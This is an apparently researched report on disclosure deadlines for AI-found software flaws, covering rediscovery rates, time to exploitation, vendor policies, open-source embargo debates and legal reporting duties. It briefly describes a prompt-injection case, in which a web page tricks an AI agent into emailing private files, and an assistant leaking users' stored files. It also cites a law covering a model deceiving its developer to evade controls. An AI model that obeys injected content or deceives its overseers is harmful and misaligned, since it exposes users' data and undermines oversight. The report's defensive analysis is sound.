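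*HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten models the files containing vulnerabilities that AI had previously found, and tested whether the models could find them again. They found most of the flaws, but only over multiple passes. Four passes found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one pass, and spreading the passes across different models helped further, because the models missed different flaws.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) had less success with six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. Even with each model given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few to establish a reliable rediscovery rate, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a vendor should not assume that every AI-found flaw is equally easy to find again.

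These tests measure whether a model can find a flaw when given the right file, but λ also depends on how often attackers scan that file. If one scan had a 1% chance of success and attackers ran one scan a day, λ would be about 0.01 per day, which gives a nearly 7% chance of discovery within a week. Ten scans a day would raise λ to about 0.1. Popular software therefore probably has a higher λ than obscure software, even if the flaws are equally hard to spot.

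Public records give some idea of how much more searching is going on. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined more than 300,000 CVE records and counted 89,749 new ones in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months a year earlier. Where they could date the code, monthly reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times their 2025 level between July and October 2026. If attackers' rate of discovery had risen by the same factor, RAND's 5.7% a year would become 30% to 48%, and the loss from holding a finished fix until day 90 would be between 7 and 13. This is a very rough guess, and it could be far too low for a flaw that a commercial model finds on its first attempt, such as one that two researchers report within hours of each other.

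### How soon attacks follow publication

Published figures for how quickly attackers exploit a flaw range from a week before the patch to 80 days after the CVE is published. They differ so much mainly because they measure different periods and count different flaws.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean time to exploit a flaw was −7 days in 2025, so attacks began on average a week before the patch. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

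A few long-running secret attacks can make the mean negative even if attackers exploit most flaws only after a patch exists. If they attacked nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days. The mean can therefore hide how much time operators usually have. In the model, attacks on unpublished flaws count towards S, so Mandiant's average mixes S with M. Lbath and colleagues also note that most of the fall happened before language models were finding flaws in real software, since the mean had already fallen to 5 days in 2023.

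VulnCheck measures from a different starting point, the CVE's publication. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analysed 495 flaws that the company added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%.

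| Source | Period measured | Flaws counted | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Patch to first exploitation | Exploited flaws in Mandiant's data | Mean of −7 days |
| Garrity | CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | Flaws newly known to be exploited | Median of 80 days |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE publication to listing by CISA | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days |

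The drop from 120 to 80 days may not mean that attackers have become faster. When the number of new CVEs jumps, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is new, so the median falls even if attackers take just as long to exploit each one. Garrity's count of early attacks supports this. About 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 were known to have been exploited within 31 days, close to the 196 and 194 he gives for 2024 and 2025, even though far more CVEs were published. Lbath and colleagues likewise found no trend since 2022 in the time from a CVE's publication to its listing by CISA. Their median is short largely because they left out flaws that took more than 90 days to be listed.

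Garrity's figures also allow a rough estimate of how often attackers use a flaw in secret. Newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same period, and 23.4% of those exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day of publication, which works out to about one published flaw in 300. The true share is higher because investigators miss some attacks, but for an ordinary flaw the estimate supports waiting for a fix. It is much less reassuring for the kinds of product that attackers prefer, such as the content management systems that run websites, which accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws.

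So far, flaws found by AI do not seem more dangerous than others after publication. Garrity counted 1,061 of them and knew of attacks on 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall rate.

However, demonstrations show that attackers could move much faster than these records suggest. With a language model's help, Anand turned the code changes from a set of security patches for React, a widely used tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The Decoder reports that such work used to take experienced people days.

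Anand's test was one person's work on one set of patches, with no unaided run for comparison. Anand has more than ten years of security experience and chose the target. The exploit made a test application unavailable but did not let Anand take it over or read its data. The test shows that a skilled person can sometimes build an exploit in half an hour, but not how often that works or whether a beginner could do it.

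Lbath and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours of seeing the public patches, and that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. But the median time from CVE to public exploit code rose to 5 days in 2026, from 1 to 2 days between 2020 and 2025. They suggest that defenders may be keeping up with the larger number of flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using these models at scale or in ways the records capture. A finder cannot tell which is true, and should probably plan for an exploit within hours if the flaw is valuable to attackers.

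AI helps attackers find secret flaws, which raises λ and makes delay more dangerous. But it also helps them turn an announcement or a patch into an exploit, which raises M for every unpatched system. Bagnall made this point when he argued that language models make it more important for everyone to patch at the same time. Faster attackers are therefore a reason to finish the fix sooner, but only sometimes a reason to publish before it is ready.

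### How long fixes take to write and install

The ten days in the worked example would be quick for many vendors. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors and allows 120 days for a fix. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026, and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder.

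A slow fix can make immediate publication the better choice. With S at 300 and attackers finding 10% of flaws a week, waiting for a fix that is ready on day 10 leads to expected harm of about 62, compared with 200 from publishing at once. If the vendor needs 100 days, the expected harm from waiting rises to about 253, and the finder would do better to publish immediately. A vendor that asks for more time should therefore be ready to explain how it will use the time and to offer a mitigation in the meantime.

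Once a fix is out, operators still have to install it. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days in the latest edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates took 27 days to reach half the machines and manual updates took 41. They add that in large organisations, a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

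How much a faster exploit matters depends on how quickly operators install the patch. Suppose they update the same fraction of the remaining machines each day, and half the machines have the patch after 43 days. Only about 8% would have it after five days, so attackers who can build an exploit in 30 minutes instead of five days gain little. If operators updated half the remaining machines every day, 97% would be safe by day five, but an exploit built in 30 minutes would arrive before most of them had been updated.

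Operators who patched slowly used to have some protection because exploits took time to write. The group that Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit. If attackers needed that long after a patch was released, about 30% of the machines in the 43-day case would be patched before the attacks began. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) advises operators to patch internet-facing systems within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and to automate updates where they can accept the risk of an outage. Few organisations can do this for everything they run, so a finder should not assume that the danger ends when a fix is released.

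For the same reason, the finder may want to hold back the technical details for a while after the patch is out. M then falls as operators install the patch, and waiting does less harm than before, because attackers who find the flaw on their own can use it only against unpatched machines. Holding back the details helps less if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, as Anand did.

### When publication helps defenders

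The model takes M as given, but economists and lawyers have tried to explain what makes it large or small. The best-known attempt, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) by the law professor Peter Swire, argues that disclosure improves security when it helps defenders more than it helps attackers. People who work on open-source software tend to assume that it will, while the military tends to assume the opposite, and each can be right in its own setting. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) proposed revisiting Swire's model now that AI can find flaws.

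In Swire's account, how well secrecy works depends on how often attackers can try. A hidden trap on a battlefield may stop the first soldiers who reach it, and they may have no chance to warn the others. Someone attacking a computer program can usually try thousands of times, learn from each failure and tell other attackers what worked. Secrecy is then less useful, unless defenders can change the system between attacks.

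The leaking assistant fits this description well. Strangers can try new wordings all day and share the ones that work, so keeping the flaw secret will protect users only briefly. AI models make it easier to keep trying and to learn from failures, which makes secrecy even less effective. But Swire's argument also depends on publication helping defenders. The assistant's users need only a warning, so the argument supports an early warning much more than full publication.

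*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which a public body such as CERT/CC decides how long a vendor may keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. In the model, the vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society, because its customers bear much of the loss. The public body can reduce this delay by shortening the secrecy period.

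The numbers from the earlier example show why. Suppose the vendor bears a tenth of its customers' losses and can finish the fix on day 10 by spending 5 on overtime, or on day 30 without overtime. At 10% a week and with S at 100, the extra 20 days add about 22 to the expected loss. The vendor bears only 2.2 of that, which is less than the overtime would cost, so it takes 30 days, although society loses far more than the vendor saves.

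Suppose the finder will publish on day 10 whatever happens. If the vendor works at the slower pace, M will have fallen only to 140 by then, compared with 20 if it uses overtime. The vendor's share of the extra 120 is 12, so paying 5 for overtime is cheaper. The threat works here because the vendor believes it and can finish in time. If no amount of overtime could produce a fix before day 30, the same threat would leave customers with the full extra loss and no fix.

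Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer protected period does not always lead to a better patch. A vendor that bears little of the loss may spend the extra weeks on other work.

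## Choosing a disclosure deadline

Nobody can calculate the best publication date for each flaw, so organisations that report many flaws usually set a standard deadline and depart from it in unusual cases. These deadlines are voluntary, unlike the legal ones that some vendors face. The usual deadline was 90 days for more than a decade, but in November 2026 two of the most active finders, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, each announced a move to 30 days. Anthropic will make the change in January 2027 for serious flaws. Project Zero, which searches widely used software for unknown flaws, will reach 30 days in two steps by January 2028.

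### Five policies compared

The table compares five policies as of early December 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out Project Zero's new rules. The other rules come from CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. Openwall hosts the private mailing lists that Linux distributors use to prepare updates before a flaw becomes public.

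| Issuer | Deadline | What starts the clock | What shortens it | What extends it | What comes out at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, patch or no patch | The initial report | Attacks in progress or an especially serious threat | A fix that requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system; negotiation | A vulnerability note, including any statement from the vendor |
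| Project Zero | 90 days, patch or no patch; 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | The report to the vendor | Attacks in progress (7 days); details already public; the vendor's request | Rare exceptions only | The technical details |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others | The report to the vendor | A patch; attacks in progress (7 days) | 14 more days if the vendor is making progress (7 if attacks have begun); longer for unusually hard fixes | Details at the deadline or after a patch; full technical details usually 45 days after the patch, or 30 under the new rules |
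| OpenAI | None | Nothing | Attacks, an unresponsive vendor or the public interest may lead to publication without consent | No limit to extend | Not specified |
| Openwall's lists | 14 days at most, preferably under 7 | The message to the list | Publication by somebody else | Nothing | Enough detail for anyone to fix the flaw; exploit code may follow 1 to 30 days later |

In its guidance to vendors, CERT/CC counts the 45-day disclosure deadline from its first attempt to contact them, so a vendor cannot gain time by leaving the message unread.

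Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies cover flaws the companies find in other people's software and do not set a deadline for outsiders who find flaws in Claude or ChatGPT. The researcher with the leaking assistant would therefore have to propose a deadline, and could cite these policies as precedents.

### The reasoning behind the numbers

Much of the disagreement over whether to set a 30-day or 90-day deadline is about how soon someone else will find the flaw. If attackers found 10% of flaws a week, the faster rate in the earlier example, they would find 36% within 30 days, 49% within 45 and 74% within 90. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, they would find only 1.4% within 90 days, so a 30-day deadline would give engineers two months less to fix the flaw while barely reducing the chance that attackers find it before disclosure. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve and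 no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, but its announcement doesn't include a rate.

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend and left its disclosure timelines open-ended. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. Both companies could be right, since Anthropic is worried about how fast attackers find flaws and OpenAI about how long vendors need to fix them. But OpenAI gave its reasons in June 2025, before most of the evidence of rapid rediscovery appeared.

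A fixed deadline avoids a lot of argument with vendors. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that it was becoming unmanageable to negotiate extensions and whether each bug was really fixed. The team has dropped its 14-day grace period and will publish on the deadline even if the flaw remains. A fixed deadline also makes the threat to publish more believable, because a vendor that has won one extension may expect another.

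Microsoft long objected to this approach. According to Dark Reading's *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors To Reveal Or Fix*, the company argued that patching requires balancing quality and timeliness, and that no set deadline can capture that balance. CERT/CC's position is partly compatible with this view, since it considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help.

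When attackers are already using a flaw, keeping it secret mostly protects the attackers. Anthropic and Project Zero set a seven-day deadline for such flaws. If there is no patch, Anthropic lets the vendor meet the deadline with a mitigation. According to Project Zero (2019), Google had extended deadlines for 10 of Project Zero's 2,103 reports by July 2025. Four of the ten concerned flaws under attack, and Google extended their deadlines from seven days to between 23 and 101 days.

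Anthropic will give serious flaws less time than minor ones, while Project Zero gives both the same time. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. The model in the previous section partly supports this. If a flaw is twice as serious, both S and M double, so the expected loss doubles for every publication date and the best date stays the same.

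That result assumes the vendor fixes every flaw at the same speed. A maintainer with more reports than time has to choose an order, and a shorter deadline for the serious ones moves them to the front. (Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's own severity rating, so a maintainer can also gain 15 days by rating a flaw as moderate.)

The policies also differ on how long to hold back details once a patch is out. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, the team waited 30 days for users to install the patch. Silvanovich says attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the wait creates a false sense of secrecy. The next table shows the day full details appear if the vendor patches early or late.

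| Patch released | Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Project Zero now | Project Zero from January 2028 | Anthropic from January 2027, serious flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 40 |
| Day 25 | Day 55 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 55 |
| Day 80 | Day 110 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 30, or 44 with an extension |

Project Zero's current 90-day rule rewards early patches. A vendor that patches on day 10 gives its users 80 days to update before the details appear, while one that patches on day 80 gives them 10. Once the deadline falls to 30 days, even a patch on day 25 will leave users only five days to update.

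A 30-day wait has limited benefit. If half of all systems have the patch after 43 days, the median in Verizon's figures, only about 38% have it after 30. Waiting keeps the method from attackers who cannot work it out from the patch, but also from defenders who want to test whether they are exposed. Openwall's compromise of describing the flaw at once and holding back only the exploit code seems sensible. Openwall suggests that the reporter delay the code for about as long as somebody else would need to write it, which could be half an hour on Anand's evidence.

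A deadline can also tempt a vendor to ship a patch that doesn't work. The Zero Day Initiative kept its 120-day limit for most flaws but allowed only 30 to 90 days for those left open by a faulty patch (Gorenc, 2022, *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*). The 30-day limit applied to most of these critical flaws that attackers were exploiting or seemed likely to exploit. Project Zero was stricter in 2020. Security Magazine reported that the team would add the details of an incomplete fix to the original report, which might already be public, and would set no new deadline.

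The number of reports that arrive together matters too. Suppose a project can fix two flaws a week and a finder has forty to report. If the finder sends them all at once with a 30-day deadline, the project will have fixed about eight when the other 32 become public. Under a pacing agreement like Anthropic's, which exempts only flaws under attack, the finder could send two reports a week. The project could then fix every flaw before its deadline, but the last two reports would not arrive for 19 weeks, so some flaws would stay open far longer than 30 days after their discovery.

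### Whether deadlines speed vendors up

For over a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero instead set a deadline for disclosure. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws in the team's count before the deadline or within a granted extension. One vendor had become 40% faster at fixing flaws over seven years, and another had doubled the frequency of its security updates.

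These figures include many fixes that took more than 90 days. Of 1,927 flaws reported after Project Zero introduced the grace period in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 (12.4%) in the next 14 days. If vendors fixed flaws at the same pace without a grace period, Project Zero would publish about 15% of its reports before a patch existed, instead of 3%. Vendors would probably adapt, since some may have used the extra days only because they were available.

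Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws does little harm. Its reports typically describe one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually find another way in. That argument is weaker now that a language model can build some of the other parts. Silvanovich still sees short-term benefits in delaying publication, which is one reason the team is lowering its deadline gradually.

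*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010), the best-known statistical study, used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. It found that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch is constant and its median time is 60 days, a factor of 2.5 would cut the median to 24 days.

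Arora and colleagues measured the effect of publication, while a deadline works through the threat of publication. A vendor that doubts the threat may not hurry. Also, no one assigned deadlines at random, so vendors might have become faster over the same years for other reasons, such as better systems for delivering updates.

Some of the improvement may also have come from vendors delaying work on other reports. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, and vendors warned Silvanovich that a very short deadline would make them neglect more severe flaws. If every finder set a 30-day deadline, no report would get priority for having one, so fixes would get faster on average only if vendors hired more engineers or made better use of the ones they had.

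The evidence is weaker still for volunteer projects. Project Zero deals largely with companies that pay engineers to write patches, but a volunteer who already spends every spare hour on security cannot do much more when a date approaches. Anthropic has not yet published some serious reports that are more than 90 days old and past its deadline, and it is giving the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. This suggests that announcing a deadline is not enough, though it does not settle how maintainers would respond to one that Anthropic enforced. Sending a usable patch with the report might help more.

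There is almost no evidence on how disclosure deadlines work for AI services. Outsiders can see when a software vendor releases a patch, but a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone, and an attack that fails today may have failed by chance rather than because of a fix. Deadlines also suit flaws that can be fixed at a definite moment, such as a missing permission check in an assistant's file store. If retraining reduces a prompt injection's success rate from one in seven to one in 200, the finder and the vendor first have to agree on whether that counts as a fix.

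### The dispute over the 90-day rule

Anand (2026) argues in *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead* that the 90-day rule depended on bugs being hard to find and exploits being harder to write, and that language models have made both easy. According to The Decoder, Anand thinks four assumptions have failed: that the finder is probably alone, that other finders will take their time, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

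The failure of the last assumption has little to do with the 90-day deadline. An attacker who works from a patch can't start until the patch is released. Anand's 30-minute React exploit is therefore a reason for operators to install updates quickly, but it is little help in deciding how long a vendor should have to write them. The online store flaw, which eleven people reported in six weeks, is much better evidence against long secrecy.

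Anand's advice is also milder than the title. Anand urges vendors to treat a critical flaw as an emergency from the moment the report arrives, researchers to push for shorter deadlines, and administrators to patch at once. Anand is clearly right that nobody should hold back a finished fix for the rest of the 90 days. When there is no fix, a shorter deadline helps only if it makes the vendor work faster or gives users a warning they can act on.

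Some open-source developers would abandon secrecy for AI-found flaws. In the discussion that Stanley started, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that projects should refuse embargoes on flaws found with public language models and write the patch in the open. Bachmeyer said that keeping a secret takes effort that can delay the patch, and that an attacker with a similar model may already know about the flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, replied to Lang that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within a few days, before developers could merge a fix.

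The Linux kernel project has adopted much of this view. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, drafted guidance on which bugs belong on the private security list, and Torvalds replied that any security bug found by AI should be public. The kernel documentation now requires people who used AI to identify a bug to treat it as public.

The earlier model shows roughly when refusing an embargo makes sense. With an embargo, a ten-day fix and attackers who find 10% of flaws a week, the expected loss was 34. Suppose that working in public cuts the time to a fix to five days and halves the extra harm from publishing without a fix, from 180 to 90. With the 20 from late installation, the loss is 110. The embargo would be worse only if λ were above 0.23, which means about an 80% chance that attackers find the flaw within a week.

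That is close to the 0.24 reports a day in Anand's store example. Refusing an embargo could therefore be reasonable for a flaw that commercial models find on the first attempt, but it looks like a bad rule for AI-found flaws in general. The threshold would be lower if developers could fix the flaw in public without anyone noticing its importance, though models make that harder.

Greg Dahlman made a similar distinction in reply to Stanley, between a flaw that somebody finds with a small model on a Mac Mini and one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. He also thought that models would speed up reporting more than fixing, and that dropping embargoes would interrupt developers and slow them down further. Bachmeyer and Dahlman disagree about whether secrecy or constant interruption delays a patch more, and neither offered measurements. A project could find out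 by comparing its own patch times for public and private reports.

The blogger jefftk prefers very short embargoes to none. The Linux distributors already use them. Openwall tells people who report kernel flaws to wait for the fix before contacting its lists, so that distributors can package and test it during the embargo. Even a short embargo can fail. According to The Decoder, Kim's five-day embargo with the distributors broke within hours, before any of them had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

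Very short embargoes suit flaws that already have a fix. If a vendor needs a month to write one, a five-day embargo means the finder will publish the flaw before it is fixed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from publicly available clues, so open-source projects need quicker ways to patch and release.

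In the abstract of an article that Schneier posted in June 2026, cybersecurity policy specialist Melissa Hathaway calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate patching on a large scale and invest in automated repair. This would help most with flaws that have no fix, or whose fixes operators are slow to install, but it does little for a finder who has to pick a disclosure date this week. One reader of Schneier's blog complained that the article offered few practical solutions, and another said it did not explain its estimate that 12 to 24 months remained to deal with the problem.

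Many people who write patches want more time. Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate cut would expose users while companies were still improving their processes, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet a deadline they knew they would miss. Because of these objections, Silvanovich spread the reduction over nearly 14 months. Anthropic is moving faster. Its change will cut maintainers' time for a serious flaw by two-thirds, although it promises to negotiate over flaws in software that is hard to update.

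A vendor's request for more time is reasonable when the vendor is working on a fix and can show what remains to be done. It is much less reasonable when the patch is finished and the vendor only wants to wait for its next scheduled release, or when nobody has started work.

### A rule of thumb

If attackers are already using the flaw, the finder should aim for a public warning and a mitigation within seven days, whether or not a patch exists. If a patch is ready and no attacks are known, the vendor should release the patch as soon as testing is complete. An embargo at that stage should last only as long as distributors need to prepare, preferably under a week and never more than two.

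If there is no patch, 30 days is a sensible starting point for a serious flaw in software that many people scan, and 45 days for other flaws. The finder should shorten the deadline if somebody else reports the same flaw, and could add a week or two if the vendor has a draft patch and a release date. A much longer extension makes sense mainly when the flaw seems hard to find and the fix requires new hardware or a change to a standard. Google allowed 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder can first publish a warning and any workaround, and hold back the exploit code.

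The company behind the leaking assistant asked for two months. The researcher could offer 30 days if the company immediately switches off the assistant's access to stored files, and two more weeks if the company is testing a permission check by then. If the company refuses to switch off access, the researcher should warn users within days, because strangers can keep reading their files for as long as the researcher stays silent.

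## Meeting legal deadlines for reporting to authorities

The company can turn down the researcher's offer of 30 days, but it cannot negotiate a deadline set by law. Several laws require vendors to tell an authority about a dangerous flaw, or about the harm it has done, in some cases within 24 hours. These laws usually require a short notice first and a fuller report later, because on the first day a vendor often knows little except that something is wrong.

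### What each law asks for

Some of these laws cover vulnerabilities and others cover incidents. The leaking assistant has had a vulnerability since engineers connected it to stored files. An incident happens when a thief uses the leak to read somebody's file. Most AI laws require reports only of very serious incidents.

| Rule and its status in December 2026 | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Time limits | Contents |
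|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaws (in force) | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU, to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in the product | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation exists | First, the EU countries where the product is available; then the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and measures taken; finally severity, impact, the fix and anything known about the attacker |
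| EU Cyber Resilience Act, severe incidents (in force) | The same | An event that harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could put malicious code on users' systems | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report a month later | First, whether the maker suspects an unlawful act; then an initial assessment; finally the likely cause and the remedies |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Providers, to national market surveillance authorities | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | An incomplete first report is allowed, with a complete one to follow |
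| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary, in use) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms; final report 60 days after resolution | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model's part in them, the response and the root cause |
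| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers, to a new state office | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | The same four items as in California |
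| China's vulnerability rule (in force since 2021) | Providers of network products, to the industry ministry | Learning of a flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it | 2 days | The product and version, the flaw's technical features, and its likely harm and reach |

The Cyber Resilience Act has required reports since 11 September 2026. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duty also covers open-source software stewards (organisations that support open-source projects) to the extent that they take part in development. Volunteers who give software away and make no money from it are generally exempt.

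The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer complaint or a media report can start the clock, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. But the law does not make manufacturers search their old products for attacks, so a company that would rather not know about attacks has a reason not to look for them. Sorena's *FAQ item index* notes that reporting does not in itself increase the manufacturer's liability, which slightly weakens that reason.

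The AI Act's duty to report incidents applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. In practice, this delays the reporting duty to the same dates.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines in days. Companies that don't sign the code must still report without undue delay.

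California requires reports for only a narrow set of incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and the second is loss of control of a model with the same result. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

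An ordinary data theft will almost never qualify. If each victim of the leaking assistant lost $1,000 in property, the incident would need more than a million victims to pass the financial threshold. The model's own conduct would also have to fit the definition.

New York's law uses nearly the same definitions because legislators amended it to match California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The main difference for a company with an emergency is the deadline, which is three days in New York and fifteen in California.

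### Patching deadlines for US agencies

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, sets deadlines for the federal civilian agencies that operate vulnerable systems. CISA (2026) issued a directive on 10 June, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Agencies must meet the new deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires matching rules by the same date.

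An agency answers four questions about each flaw: whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. Each question has two possible answers, so there are 16 combinations.

According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), agencies have three days to fix a known exploited flaw that gives attackers total control, and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. The three-day limit can also apply to a flaw not yet listed as exploited if it gives total control of an exposed system and attackers can automate the attack. Most other exploited flaws get 14 days, some lesser ones get 60, and a flaw with favourable answers to all of the directive's four questions can wait for the next major upgrade. Wiley Rein's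 *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) describes the strictest tier more narrowly, as applying only when all four answers are bad, so agencies should check the directive's own table.

Three days is very fast by current standards. At the median pace in Verizon's figures, only about 5% of systems would have a patch by then. Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". But the strictest limits will probably apply to only a few flaws. In CISA's first analysis, at one large agency, 1% of vulnerability instances fell in the three-day group and over 60% in the group that can wait.

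Wiley Rein also objects that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. An agency can disable the vulnerable software or take it off the internet instead of fixing it (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*), but that may be hard with a system the public relies on.

### A serious flaw that nobody has exploited

In an earlier example, a researcher used a web page to trick an AI agent into emailing out private files. If the company's logs contain no sign of a real attack, it probably has no duty in Europe or the United States to report the flaw to anyone, even though the flaw could affect millions of people.

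The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report an exploited flaw applies only if a malicious actor exploited it, and the researcher is not one. cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, says that a manufacturer who patches a flaw before anyone exploits it follows its normal procedures and does not have to report. The law's duty to report severe incidents also covers events "capable" of doing harm, but an unexploited flaw is hard to describe as an event. The AI Act and its code require reports only after harm has happened. California and New York do the same, except when a model deceives its developer. CISA's directive sets out what agencies must patch and does not require vendors to report anything. It also relies on CVEs, which flaws in hosted AI services often lack.

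China's rule does cover the flaw. A provider selling the agent there would have two days to report it to the ministry.

The company or the researcher can still report voluntarily in the EU, though Sorena notes that response teams may deal with mandatory reports first. If someone other than the manufacturer reports an exploited flaw, the team must tell the manufacturer without undue delay, which gives the finder another way to reach a vendor that ignores email.

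The gap will shrink in December 2027, when the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply. Manufacturers will then have to fix known vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about them once an update is available, whether or not anyone has exploited them. They still won't have to report unexploited flaws to an authority. This limit seems reasonable, because AI now finds so many flaws that the most important reports would be easy to miss if manufacturers had to report them all.

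### An attack discovered on a Monday

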